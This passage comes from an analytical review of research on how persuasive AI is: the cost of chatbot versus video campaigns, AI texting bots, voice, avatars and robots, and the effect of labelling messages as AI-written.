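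In their paper on persuasion risks, Chen and colleagues estimated the cost of persuading people by video and by chatbot. They divided the cost of reaching one person by the effect about a month later, which was about 5 points for both. They asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the video's effect would remain if people saw it as a YouTube advertisement. The median answer was 14%, but the researchers used the lowest, 1%. For the chatbot, they assumed the whole effect would remain. They bought advertisements on Meta's social networks and recruited people through Prolific, a site for paid research participants, to find out what a conversation costs.

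| Method | Cost per view or conversation | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video as a YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
| Chatbot, through an advertisement on Meta | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chatbot, through an advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

*Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) gives the published range for chatbots as $48 to $75 per persuaded voter. The claim that chatbots are cheaper than video depends almost entirely on the assumption that only 1% of the video's effect survives. If 2% survived, the video would cost $50 per persuaded voter, about the same as the chatbot. At the experts' median of 14%, the video would cost about $7, and the chatbot would be seven to ten times as expensive. The price of $0.05 per view is also high, since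 Google's own figures were below a cent.

The assumption about the chatbot is also generous. Chen and colleagues compared transcripts and found that people who came through Prolific were more persuadable, or more willing to engage, than those who came through Meta. Hedrih adds that participants may have seen the AI as more neutral because they used it in a scientific study. The comparison therefore gives little reason to think that chatbots persuade voters more cheaply than videos of people do.

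The researchers also concluded that traditional methods are currently much easier to scale. Prolific has only about 110,000 active users in the United States, enough for perhaps 5,500 extra votes. On Meta, only 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering $1 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. YouTube estimated that a month of advertising could reach 42 million people, which would mean 21,000 extra votes on the 1% assumption.

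The estimates for Meta are less discouraging than that conclusion suggests. Chen and colleagues calculate that if half of American adults saw the advertisement and responded at the same rate, it would start 1.1 million conversations and win 57,000 votes. That is about 4 votes per 10,000 people reached, compared with 5 for YouTube. The chatbot's much larger effect on each person who talks to it nearly makes up for how few people will do so. The researchers say 57,000 may be an upper limit, because people respond more readily to a university than to other sponsors.

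The main obstacle would be a shortage of people willing to talk politics with a bot, rather than money. Scaling up the researchers' spending gives a cost of about $4 million, while AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* puts spending on online political advertising in the 2024 American election cycle at $1.9 billion.

### Bots that text first

American campaigns are now trying to find those people by text message. *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026) reports that companies train bots to sound like candidates, hold personal conversations with thousands of voters at once, and collect data on what each voter wants. One company, Convos, worked on 10 campaigns in 2025 and aimed for more than 100 in 2026. Its representative calls the bot "the greatest volunteer you've ever had" and promises a reply within 30 seconds in any language.

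In WNYC's version of the same story, *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, another such company, says that 5 to 10% of people reply. Of those, 10 to 20% exchange ten or more texts, so a campaign would have to contact 50 to 200 people to get one long conversation. The company had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, about one for every hundred texts, which is close to the rate for the advertisement on Meta.

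A canvasser who got a hearing at just one door in ten would beat that rate. People may be even less likely to answer a text if they know software sent it. But a canvasser who holds thirty conversations a day would need 700 to 1,000 days to match the bot's total. A body makes any one person more likely to listen, but it also limits how many people a persuader can approach.

These figures come from a company with a commercial interest, and they measure replies, not changed minds or votes. Ordinary campaign texts, which don't hold a conversation, have small effects on behaviour. Northeastern Global News' *Political texts can boost voter turnout but only slightly study finds* reports a study in which they raised turnout in the 2018 midterm elections by 0.25 percentage points, or 2.5 extra voters per 1,000 people. A bot that answers questions might do better, but only with voters who reply.

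### Why reach can outweigh skill

Tappin (2025) argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that researchers pay too much attention to how well a message persuades each person who sees it. The most widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones. An AI that moves 10,000 people by 13 points has less total effect than an advertisement that moves a million people by 1 point (130,000 against 1,000,000, multiplying people by points).

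AI was less than twice as persuasive as the typing canvassers, so canvassers who got twice as many people to listen would make up the difference. Wording and bodily cues both affect how people respond once they are listening. If Tappin is right, both matter less to a mass campaign than the size of its audience.

Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, think fears about AI and public opinion are likely to prove exaggerated. They expect most people to go on consuming little political news, whatever AI can write, and lasting, large-scale changes of opinion to remain difficult. Much of this forecast rests on how the public has behaved when those with a political message had to seek people out. Hackenburg and colleagues add that online platforms can require proof of identity from anyone who wants to send messages, and will probably require more as AI improves.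 Canvassers can go door to door without this check.

A chatbot that people already use doesn't need to attract an audience first. Hundreds of millions of people talk with general-purpose chatbots every week, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite research showing that these people sometimes discuss politics with them and that doing so can shift their views. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that six leading chatbots had 121 million daily users in March 2025. If one in a hundred asked about politics, there would be 1.2 million such conversations a day, more than the researchers thought they could start by advertising to half of American adults.

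Most of those users want help with an essay or a recipe, and a chatbot that kept bringing up the minimum wage would probably lose them. It would have to influence people through its answers to questions they chose to ask, and whoever decides how it answers would control that influence. Although Nyhan and colleagues are sceptical about persuasion, they expect one of AI's larger political effects to come from governments that build their preferred narratives into it.

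To sway one particular official, a persuader needs that person's attention, not a large audience. A stranger's email would probably go unread, and a visitor might get ten minutes. If the official already uses an AI system to summarise documents and draft replies, that system has their attention for much of the working day.

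## AI that persuades by voice

A voice gives an AI system without a body one of the bodily cues that text lacks. Listeners can hear warmth or urgency in it, and they may feel more strongly that they are dealing with someone. But an AI communicates more slowly by voice than in text.

So speaking could make an AI more persuasive in one way and less in another. People don't face this trade-off when they switch from typing to speaking, because speech is more expressive and much faster than typing.

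### How speech would change the pace

The elite debaters who competed with AI in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues typed about 54 words in 95 seconds. Assuming they speak at 150 words a minute, they could say about 240 in that time. The AI's replies averaged 294 words, which would take about two minutes to say.

The AI sent an average of 6.5 replies per conversation, so it wrote about 1,900 words, which would take nearly 13 minutes to say aloud without pausing. The median typed conversation lasted only 14 minutes, including the time participants spent reading and writing.

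What matters for changing opinions is probably how many factual claims fit into that time. In a 14-minute call where the persuader does half the talking, the persuader says about 1,050 words. The number of claims then depends on how many words each one takes:

| Persuader | Words per claim when typing | Claims in a typed conversation | Claims in a 14-minute call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coached elite debaters | about 60 | 4 or 5 | about 17 |
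| AI, as wordy as at full speed | about 52 | about 37 | about 20 |
| AI, as concise as when slowed down | about 29 | about 12 | about 36 |

In text, the full-speed AI made about eight times as many claims as the coached debaters. On the phone, it would make between slightly more and twice as many as they did. The full-speed and slow AI differed in effect by 2.6 percentage points per doubling of claims. If the same rate held on the phone, the debaters' effect would rise from 9.7 points to nearly 15, while the AI's, which was 13.8 points in text, would be between 11.5 and just under 14. The AI would go from leading by about 4 points to trailing by 1 to 3.

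This prediction comes from typed conversations, and nobody has tested it. It probably overstates how persuasive the debaters would be. *Voice-based debate with an AI adversary is associated with increased divergent ideation* (Modi Jain and Wang, 2026) analysed 957 debates between university students and an AI opponent, and found that spoken debates were wordier and more repetitive than typed ones. If the debaters used twice as many words per claim when speaking, they would make only about nine claims and reach about 12 percentage points, roughly level with the AI. But the spoken debates also covered a wider range of ideas, so not all of the extra words were filler.

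The figure of 36 claims for a concise AI may also be too high. It would mean a new claim every 12 seconds of speech, which would be hard to follow, and Chaiken and Eagly found that difficult messages were less persuasive on tape than in writing.

People also can't skim speech. A woman who worries that a congestion charge would ruin local shops can skim a long written reply for the part about shops, but on the phone she has to wait for it or interrupt. Interrupting might help the AI persuade her, because it would learn what she cares about before spending time on other points.

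Some commercial assistants already say less by voice than in text. *Not the Same Protector* (2026), a study of how assistants step in to protect users, compared replies to typed and spoken messages, with 30 replies for each model and interface. Claude's median reply was 217 words in text and 76 by voice, or about 30 seconds of speech. Replies from Gemini and Grok were about a ninth as long by voice as in text, while GPT's were about the same length (118 words in text and 113 by voice). A campaign could instruct its AI to talk for longer, but an assistant that answers in 30 seconds loses much of the amount of content that made typed AI persuasive.

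### What happens on the phone

In *The Sound of Persuasion*, researchers at Brigham Young University had 4,300 people talk by phone with lifelike AI agents that tried to change their views on a political topic. The agents all had the same instructions, but the researchers randomly gave each one a male or female voice. This comparison is hard to make with human persuaders, because men and women tend to argue differently as well as sound different.

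Overall, the experiment showed no detectable difference in persuasiveness between male and female voices. But female voices were less persuasive when they argued for positions that clash with stereotypes about women, and there was no similar drop for male voices arguing for positions that clash with stereotypes about men. Preece, in *Gender, Political Persuasion, and Generative AI*, relates this pattern to gender role congruity theory, which holds that people judge speakers more harshly when they depart from what is expected of their sex.

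No woman was speaking on any of these calls, so the penalty came from what listeners associated with the sound of the voice, much as Fuchs would expect. The result also shows that a voice can make an argument less persuasive. A typed message from a writer of unknown sex would avoid this penalty.

The experiment compared one voice with another rather than with text, so it doesn't show whether speaking made the AI more persuasive. The published abstract also gives no figure for how far the calls moved opinions.

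Tone matters in sales calls too. Jia, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Voice Assortment Problem*, ran five field experiments with 123,946 automated calls and found no single best voice. Gentle and stern tones both did better than a flirtatious one. The voice's apparent age made no overall difference, and its gender mattered only in combination with its tone. The results also varied with the customer's gender, the price of the product, the size or rank of the city, and whether the call came on a weekday or a weekend.

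In these calls, plain statements also worked better than questions, including rhetorical ones. Argyle and colleagues found something similar in typed conversations, where an AI that mostly asked questions often did worst.

A voice might also help by making the speaker sound certain, although certainty may not have been important to AI's success in the typed contest. Hackenburg and colleagues counted words that strengthen a claim, such as "absolutely", and words that soften one, such as "perhaps". The AI used fewer of both than the human persuaders, and adjusting for them did not reduce its lead. That evidence covers only wording, and a confident tone of voice may affect people differently from confident wording.

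A voice alone is not enough to persuade people. In *Do Robotic Calls from Credible Sources Influence Voter Turnout or Vote Choice?*, Shaw, Green and colleagues (2012) found that recorded political calls raised neither turnout nor support for the candidate. By contrast, Kalla and Broockman's canvassers reduced prejudice through phone conversations. The studies differ in too many ways to isolate the reason, but one difference is that a recording can't respond to what the voter says. An AI caller can, so the failure of recorded calls is weak evidence of how well it would do.

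### Whether people trust a spoken chatbot more

Several experiments have compared how much people trust spoken and typed chatbots. Trust is not the same as persuasion, but if people were much more willing to believe a chatbot they could hear, that might partly make up for speech leaving time for fewer claims.

*Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024) describes an experiment with 2,165 American adults. Each participant clicked through prewritten questions about health, careers, medications, travel and cooking, and a simulated language model gave prewritten answers. One group only read the answers, while the other also heard a synthetic female voice speak them.

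People who heard the voice rated the system as more human-like and its answers as more accurate. But they did not rate it as more trustworthy overall, consider it less risky to rely on, or feel less need to check its answers elsewhere. The people who found the system most human-like also trusted it most, but this may be because trusting people are more willing to see a machine as human.

This design removes much of the disadvantage of speech, because the answers stayed on the screen. Listeners could read ahead or reread a sentence, which isn't possible on a phone call.

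*Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl, Klein and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with 1,222 people. Participants received identical information in one of three ways: a voice like that of Amazon's Alexa with no transcript, a video of a chatbot typing out its answer, or a static encyclopedia page. The information on half the topics contained errors or contradictions. Participants could not ask questions.

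People found the voice more credible than the typing chatbot in the first experiment, but in the second the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. They found the voice more credible than the encyclopedia page in both experiments, but they were also worse at telling accurate passages from faulty ones when they listened than when they read the page. Compared with the typing chatbot, the voice made errors harder to spot only in the first experiment.

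Anderl and colleagues also asked how much people felt they were dealing with an intelligent being. On a scale from 1 to 7, the averages were:

| Presentation | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| Typing chatbot | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Encyclopedia page | 2.5 | 2.6 |

The typing chatbot created at least as much social presence as the voice. This is surprising if voice is what makes people sense a mind, as experiments by Schroeder and colleagues on human speakers might suggest. In those experiments, readers saw a transcript, whereas here they watched an answer appear as if someone were typing it. The impression of a live reply may create much of the social presence that a voice would otherwise provide. Participants also found the voice harder to process and less enjoyable than the typing chatbot, though the voice was in the style of Alexa and the results may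 not apply to newer, more expressive systems.

Tessitore et al. had people use ChatGPT by text or by speech for tasks based on stories. On a nine-item questionnaire, those who spoke with it reported greater general trust in technological systems, a difference of 0.59 standard deviations (p = 0.019). They did not rate ChatGPT as more truthful or useful, and they had no fewer doubts about its accuracy. With nine items, one result like this could easily occur by chance. If the two groups were equal in size, these figures imply only about 65 participants.

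These experiments suggest that a voice sometimes makes information seem a little more accurate but does little to increase trust in the machine providing it. They mostly concern neutral facts, which people have less reason to resist than an argument against their own politics.

People may also be less forthcoming when they speak to an AI than when they type. Iglesias and Packard (2023), in *Text vs. Voice*, found that people prefer to disclose information to another person by voice but to an AI by text, which they see as the natural way for a machine to communicate. If a caller knows that the voice is a machine and keeps her objections to herself, an AI that persuades by answering objections has less to respond to.

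### Comparing the same AI in speech and text

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have randomly assigned people to a typed or spoken version of the same AI persuader and measured how far their opinions moved. A few come close. Modi Jain and Wang compared typed and spoken debates, but they studied how students expressed their ideas. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports a trial in which people used ChatGPT by text or voice for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. ChatGPT wasn't used to persuade anyone, and the researchers asked whether people would choose to talk to an AI or a human.

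A simple comparison of speech with text could also mislead. If a voice alone added the 2 to 3 points that video added in the experiment by Wittenberg and colleagues, it would roughly offset the 2 points or so that a wordy AI might lose by making fewer claims in speech. The comparison would then show little or no difference, even though voice and pace had both affected people.

To separate the effect of the voice from that of its slower pace, researchers could add a third group who read the AI's replies as text shown at the speed of speech. Comparing this group with people who read faster text would show how much the slower pace reduces persuasion, and comparing it with people who listen would show how much the voice adds. Comparing the AI with people would also require human persuaders who speak, since the debaters would probably gain the most from speaking instead of typing.

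### Cloned voices

Software can also copy a particular person's voice from recordings. Suppose a man gets a call in his daughter's voice asking for money after an accident, and he sends it because he believes she is in trouble. A stranger's voice that sounded just as human probably wouldn't have persuaded him, but a text message that seemed to come from his daughter's phone might have.

A cloned voice works because the listener mistakes it for someone they already know and trust. Its success would be evidence of how much people rely on a familiar voice to tell who is calling, rather than evidence that a voice or a body makes arguments more persuasive.

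A recognised source doesn't guarantee success either. The recorded calls that Shaw and colleagues tested came from credible sources but changed neither turnout nor votes. A cloned voice reading the same message would presumably do no better. Cloning is more dangerous when the listener would do what the real person asked without needing an argument, as a father might for his daughter or an employee for her manager. Hanging up and calling the real person on a known number is a better defence than listening for flaws in the voice, because it works even if the copy is perfect.

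## AI with a face or a robot body

An avatar gives a synthetic voice a face, and a robot adds a body in the same room as the listener. If people respond to bodies as the embodiment argument claims, each addition should make an AI more persuasive, or at least make it seem more like someone worth listening to.

Giving AI a face or a body has had mixed effects on persuasion. Talking avatars persuaded more people than a text chatbot did to make one easy choice. Synthetic presenters did as well as real ones in some health messages and worse in another. Robots seem to be more persuasive when they are physically present, but most of the evidence for this predates language models.

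### Talking avatars and a text chatbot

In *Whale You Go Green?*, Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026) randomly assigned 576 Americans to six groups. Four groups talked aloud with an animated figure: a beluga whale, a likeness of the climate activist Greta Thunberg, a likeness of the actress Emma Watson, or an unnamed woman. A fifth group typed with a chatbot, and a sixth had no conversation. The conversations were about sustainability and lasted at least five minutes. Before and afterwards, everyone chose between two products at the same price in each of four categories, such as shampoo and fruit. One product in each pair had less packaging.

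All four avatars did better than the text chatbot on these choices. The table shows by how much, with attitudes to the environment converted to a 0 to 100 scale.

| Avatar | Extra low-packaging choices, out of four | Lead in attitude change |
|---|---|---|
| Beluga whale | 0.51 | 6.9 points |
| Greta Thunberg | 0.60 | 4.4 points |
| Emma Watson | 0.50 | 3.3 points |
| Unnamed woman | 0.40 | 1.8 points |

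The unnamed woman gives the fairest comparison with the chatbot, because the two had parallel instructions, the same facts and equally ordinary identities. People who talked with her chose about one more low-packaging product in every ten choices than people who talked with the chatbot (confidence interval 0.10 to 0.67 out of four). She also did better on attitudes, but that difference could easily be chance. None of the avatars made people more willing to pledge part of a bonus to a climate cause or to share information about the climate, compared with having no conversation.

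The experiment can't show whether the face, the voice or the spoken exchange made the difference, because the avatar combined all three. Speaking is also faster than typing, so people may have exchanged more words in five minutes with an avatar than with the chatbot. Credibility doesn't seem to explain the difference, since the unnamed woman and the chatbot both scored 4.69 out of 7 for it.

The choices were also hypothetical, since nobody bought or received any of the products. After five minutes of talking about packaging, most people could probably guess which shampoo they were supposed to pick. The chatbot users could guess this too, but people who have just talked with an AI that has a face may be more eager to please.

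The text chatbot had no measurable effect on product choices compared with no conversation (a difference of 0.002 out of four). This is surprising because text-only AI has done well elsewhere. The likely reason is that the researchers gave every AI in the experiment very little to say. Each could bring up one comparison about refill packs, and otherwise gave figures only when someone asked. By contrast, the AI that beat the elite debaters made about 37 factual claims per conversation. A face and a voice evidently helped an AI that had few facts to offer.

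The whale changed attitudes the most, beating the unnamed woman by about 5 points out of 100, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. It described the changing Arctic in the first person and talked about its home and its pod. Presumably no participant thought a real whale was speaking, and nobody had lived through what it described. So a story about living in a body can move people even when the speaker obviously has no such body.

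When about half the participants returned two months later, only the whale group still made reliably more low-packaging choices than the group that had no conversation. Some people in the whale group had talked with the whale again in the meantime, so this result doesn't show how long the effect of a single conversation lasts.

### Why 92 people are too few

*Future You* (Albrecht, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for a talking face. In the study, 92 Americans spent about seven minutes with an AI. For three quarters of them, the AI played the participant as they might be in 30 years, using details from their life. One group chatted with this older self by text, a second heard it speak in a copy of their own voice, and a third also saw an aged version of their face move as it spoke. The control group talked with a neutral, impersonal voice.

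All three versions of the older self made people feel more connected to their future than the control did. Adjusted for starting scores, the gain over the control group was 0.60 points for text, 0.76 for voice and 0.74 for the avatar. The differences between the three were not statistically significant. Albrecht and colleagues conclude that how compelling the conversation feels matters more than the form it takes.

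With 23 people in each group, the experiment can't support that conclusion. The smallest difference that two groups of *n* people can reliably reveal, in standard deviations, is approximately

d ≈ 2.8 × √(2/n).

The term √(2/n) is the standard error of the difference between the two averages, or how much that difference would typically vary by chance. A measured difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors to be significant at the usual 5% level. If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the measured one would be too small half the time. A true difference of 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84) produces a significant result in 80% of experiments, which is what researchers usually mean by "reliably".

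For 23 people per group, the formula gives 2.8 × √(2/23), or about 0.8 standard deviations, which would be a very large effect for a change of format. For the 95 people per group in the whale experiment, it gives about 0.4, which matches the figure Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn calculated for their own study.

The unnamed woman's advantage on product choices was also roughly 0.4 standard deviations. If a talking face helped that much in *Future You*, an experiment of that size would fail to detect it almost three times in four. When people try to persuade other people, video changes opinions by only about 0.1 standard deviations more than text does. Detecting a difference that small would take nearly 1,600 people per group, or somewhat fewer if the researchers adjusted for starting scores, and both avatar experiments had far fewer.

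The design of *Future You* also limits what it can show about faces. The text group saw the aged portrait too, so the experiment compared a still face with a talking one and had no faceless version. It measured hope and a sense of connection to the future, and the AI wasn't meant to change anyone's opinion.

These two experiments therefore don't contradict each other. Other research is also mixed. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn cite a virtual-reality experiment in which giving an AI a body made it feel more present but did not reliably lead people to choose healthier snacks.

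### Synthetic presenters and real ones

Comparing an avatar with a real person on video tests whether a synthetic face is as persuasive as a human one. Three experiments on health messages kept the wording the same and used a scale from 1 to 7 to measure what people intended to do.

*Effectiveness of Humanized AI Avatars and Messenger Gender for Dental Postprocedure Instructions* (Benadof, Cabezas and Schwartz, 2026) asked 650 Americans to imagine needing a dental implant, then showed them a video about looking after it. The presenter was a real woman, a realistic avatar or a cartoon-like one. The researchers told some of the avatar viewers that AI had generated the video. The experiment took place in December 2023, so the avatars are older than the publication date suggests.

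*The detachment of responsibility* (Wang, Wu and Ni, 2026) reports a study of video messages about screening for pancreatic cancer. The researchers filmed a man and used AI to make a digital copy of him. They showed 211 people in China either the film or the copy, and introduced him as either a cancer doctor or a blogger. They labelled the copy's video as AI-generated, but told everyone that the man had written the message himself.

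In *Splitting Source Evaluation and Compliance*, Sartore and Signori showed 338 women aged 40 to 80 a written recommendation to have a mammogram or start psychotherapy. The recommendation came with either a human professional or a realistic avatar, which the researchers openly described as artificial.

| Experiment | Format | AI label | Intention, real person | Intention, realistic avatar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
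| Benadof and colleagues | video | no | 6.52 | 6.53 |
| Benadof and colleagues | video | yes | 6.52 | 6.36 |
| Wang and colleagues | video | yes | 5.80 | 5.44 |
| Sartore and Signori | text with an image | yes | 4.72 | 4.82 |

Only Wang and colleagues found that the avatar clearly lowered people's intentions, by 0.36 points, or 6 on a scale from 0 to 100. The results for the unlabelled dental avatar and the avatar that accompanied a written text are precise enough to make a drop that large unlikely. The disagreement is therefore probably due to differences between the experiments rather than chance, and several of these differences could be responsible.

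Sartore and Signori suggest that their avatar didn't lower intentions because they were completely open that it was artificial, whereas earlier researchers had concealed this or only hinted at it. But the avatar in the cancer experiment did lower intentions, even though the video was labelled and the researchers excluded people who couldn't say whether they had seen a person or an avatar. Labelling alone therefore can't explain the different results.

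The format may matter more. Women who read a recommendation beside a picture could judge the text and mostly ignore the face, but viewers of the cancer video had to watch and listen to the synthetic man throughout.

The messages also asked for very different things. Almost anyone who has just had an implant will follow the care instructions. The real presenter scored 6.52 out of 7, so a better one could not have scored much higher. Screening for pancreatic cancer, by contrast, can involve scans and an internal examination, and healthy people can easily put it off. A presenter's influence may show up only when people are undecided.

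The dental experiment also measured whether people would return to the same dentist, which depended more on trust. The labelled realistic avatar scored 0.31 points lower than the real woman, or about 5 points out of 100, close to the loss in the cancer experiment. People seem willing to take routine instructions from an avatar they know is artificial, while thinking slightly less of the dentist who uses one.

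In the cancer experiment, Wang and colleagues asked how responsible the speaker was for the accuracy of the information and for its consequences. People held the man's avatar less responsible than the man himself, and the drop was larger when he appeared as a doctor. Unlike an avatar, a doctor who gives bad advice can lose patients or a licence. This difference is close to Fuchs's view that a machine has nothing at stake, and the experiment suggests that listeners sometimes notice it.

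This explanation rests only on a correlation, though. People answered the questions about responsibility and intention in the same survey, so someone who disliked the avatar for another reason might have rated it low on both. Lower ratings for warmth also accounted for part of the effect.

### Generated video and written text

An AI can also present its case in a generated video. *The Promise of AI-Generated Video Designs for Survey Experiments in International Relations* (2026) compared four ways of presenting a foreign policy situation: an AI-generated video, a long text with AI-generated images, the long text alone, and a short written description. The researchers had expected the video to provoke the strongest feelings and shift policy preferences the most.

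The video's effects were indistinguishable from those of the plain long text, and slightly weaker than those of the text with images. All three of these longer, more detailed versions did better than the short description on every measure except how attentive people were. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed, but its result fits the idea that AI changes opinions mainly by supplying information.

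This is weaker evidence about faces, because a film's scenes and events can move people, as can anyone who speaks in it. But it does show that a more realistic format isn't always more persuasive.

### When an almost human face puts people off

In 1970, the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori suggested that people warm to a machine as it becomes more like a human, but find it eerie when it looks almost human and something is still slightly wrong. Researchers call this dip in warmth the *uncanny valley*. For example, people may enjoy a cartoon face with two dots for eyes but feel uneasy about a lifelike one whose smile doesn't reach its eyes.

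This unease could cancel out the benefit of having a face. Suppose a face makes an AI 3 points more persuasive because people feel they are dealing with someone, but its odd expression lowers that by 3 points because people trust it less. The experiment would show no difference between the avatar and text, even though the face had two effects. Video adds only 2 or 3 points when the speaker is human, so a little unease could be enough to cancel the gain.

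*Future You* may have been especially prone to this problem. Albrecht and colleagues cite research in which people found avatars with their own faces eerier than avatars with strangers' faces or a voice alone. They also cite evidence that people trust an avatar less when its face and voice are not equally realistic. In their experiment, people rated the text and voice versions as more realistic than the control, but did not rate the talking face, the most elaborate version, clearly higher than the control. This is only weak evidence because the experiment had so few participants.

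Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn tried to keep their avatars from seeming eerie by giving them softened features and an animated look. This may be one reason the avatars did well, but the researchers didn't ask participants whether the avatars seemed eerie, so the results can't confirm it.

Making a face less realistic can also make it less persuasive. In the dental experiment, the unlabelled cartoon-like avatar reduced people's intention to follow the instructions by about 4 points out of 100 and their willingness to return to the dentist by about 8. The unlabelled realistic avatar had no reliable effect on either, even though people rated its appearance lower than the real woman's. This is the opposite of what the uncanny valley would predict. A cartoon may look out of place giving advice after surgery, whereas a cartoon whale suits a conversation about the sea.

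The other health experiments don't clearly support the idea either. In the cancer experiment, how natural the speaker seemed did not reliably explain why the copy did worse. Sartore and Signori report that people found their avatar eerier than the human, but the averages they print are lower for the avatar (4.38) than for the human (5.25). They may have scored the scale in reverse, but the result is hard to use until that is clear.

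The uncanny valley could explain why some avatars fail to help, but researchers should measure viewers' unease before relying on this explanation. It may also apply less over time, since unease about faulty expressions should fade as the software improves. Doubts about who is responsible for a message might remain.

*An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* (Hamada and Gu, 2026) describes software that adds an animated figure to an ordinary voice assistant, such as ChatGPT's voice mode, without changing the assistant's voice or settings. Researchers can show one group no figure, another a still figure, and a third a figure whose mouth moves with the voice. Comparing the groups could help separate the effect of the face from the effect of its movement.

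People may say different things to a face, and the AI will then reply differently, so the software doesn't keep the conversations identical. The comparison would measure the total effect of the face, including those changes. To isolate the face's direct effect, researchers would have to play everyone the same recording. Hamada and Gu have built the tool but have not yet tested whether the figure affects people.

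### Robots in the room

Even a realistic avatar stays on a screen, but a robot can stand beside someone, point at things and get in the way. Researchers can therefore use robots to test co-presence without a living body. The review *Embodiment in Socially Interactive Robots* (2019) lists distance, gaze and gesture among the extra means of communication that a body provides. The benefit of a body is less obvious for a robot that mainly talks than for one that has to move objects.

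The best-known experiments on this point are dated, since they used robots without language models. In *The Benefits of Interactions with Physically Present Robots over Video-Displayed Agents* (2011), Bainbridge, Hart and Kim had people move books with a humanoid robot that was either in the room or shown on live video. People readily greeted the robot and cooperated with it in both cases, but they were more likely to comply with its unusual request to throw books away if it was in the room.

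The request to put the books in the bin was a small test of compliance, and people could comply without believing that the books belonged there. Being in the same room as the robot seems to have mattered little for ordinary cooperation and more when people had a reason to hesitate. This is similar to what happens when a human asks for a favour in person, although a robot's gesture towards a real object may also be easier to understand in the room than on a screen.

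*The benefit of being physically present* (Li, 2015) reviewed 33 experimental works comparing physical robots with robots and virtual characters on screens. Robots were more persuasive, and viewed more favourably, when they were physically present than when they were shown on a screen. On a screen, however, a real robot did no better than a virtual character. Li concludes that the advantage comes from sharing a space with the robot, not from the robot simply having a physical body.

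This finding supports one part of the embodiment argument, Dreyfus's belief that being in the same room matters. But the robots had no needs or feelings and could not be vulnerable as a person is, so whatever their physical presence added did not depend on a lived body. A machine could therefore gain some of the advantage that Dreyfus attributed to people.

In 2008, Kiesler and colleagues found that people were more likely to choose a healthy snack after getting health advice from a robot in the room than from a robot on video or a character on a screen. Participants actually chose a snack, so the result is better evidence about behaviour than a stated intention would be.

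A physical body can also distract people. In an experiment by Powers and colleagues, people remembered less of a conversation with a robot in the room than of one with a virtual robot, perhaps because the physical robot was a novelty. If a language model persuades people mainly by giving them facts, a body that makes them miss some of those facts could make it less persuasive. A robot might then be better than a chatbot at getting someone to choose an apple, but worse at convincing them that a congestion charge would work.

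The older results are also hard to apply today, partly because robots were probably a novelty to many participants. The robots usually followed a script or had a hidden human operator. Scripts made the comparisons fairer by keeping the words the same, but they left the robots with little except their presence to persuade people.

### Robots that run on language models

Darwesh, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Effect of Robotic Embodiment and Empathetic Tone of LLMs*, compared GPT-4o in a robot body with GPT-4o on a laptop. Sixty people read about Katie Banks, a fictional young woman with family and money problems, then talked about her with either Pepper, a humanoid robot that gestures as it speaks, or a laptop chatbot that spoke and displayed its words. The AI told them about a fundraiser that needed volunteers to stuff envelopes, and afterwards they said how many hours they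 would give.

Those who had talked with the robot offered an average of 3.7 hours, and those who had talked with the laptop offered 3.8. People didn't rate the robot as more trustworthy or likeable than the laptop, or feel a stronger social presence with it. An empathetic way of speaking made no clear difference compared with a neutral one.

By the same sample-size formula, an experiment with 30 people per group could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations, or two hours. The paper's test of the hours appears to use only 30 people in total, which would make it even less sensitive. The experiment could therefore have missed a modest benefit from the robot's body. But the result makes it unlikely that the robot doubled the hours people offered, which would be roughly the effect that asking in person had for small favours between strangers.

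One important difference between the two situations is that people recorded their hours in a questionnaire after the conversation, so nobody had to give the robot a final refusal while it waited for an answer. In a better test, the robot would ask directly and researchers would count who turned up to stuff envelopes.

Vonschallen, Finsler and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring persuasive Interactions with generative social Robots*, had a robot make direct requests. In a pilot study, 12 people divided money between fictional charities, lessons between school subjects, and ingredients within a meal. The robot, Pepper, running on a version of GPT-4, then argued for giving more to whichever option had received the least. People followed its suggestion in 22 of 36 cases (61%).

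Most of the suggestions asked for little, such as moving 10 francs out of an imaginary 100. The researchers found no sign that people's broader attitudes to the topics had changed. One participant followed all three of the robot's suggestions but said it was not persuasive at all because it felt too robotic.

The pilot didn't test the same small suggestions without a robot, so a chatbot might have done equally well. Pepper also paused for about three seconds before replying, people couldn't interrupt it, and its software misheard something in 39% of what they said. The researchers have since built a faster system, so later experiments may test robots more fairly.

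The participants had already agreed to talk to these robots, so none of the robots had to attract an audience. A robot that approaches someone in a shop would be harder to ignore than a text message, at least while robots are unusual. But each robot, like a canvasser, can reach only the people near it.

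## Whether knowing the speaker is a machine weakens its influence

Being known to be a machine is a separate handicap from lacking a body, because a chatbot has no body whether or not people realise it is a chatbot. Developers can give an AI a warmer voice or a more lifelike face, but neither removes this handicap if the listener knows the speaker is a machine.

So far, knowing that the speaker is a machine seems to make little difference to how persuasive its arguments about policy are. It seems to matter more when the machine offers comfort, sells something or asks for a promise.

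### The same message under three labels

In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) had 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some people that an expert AI model had written it and others that a human policy expert had. The rest saw no label.

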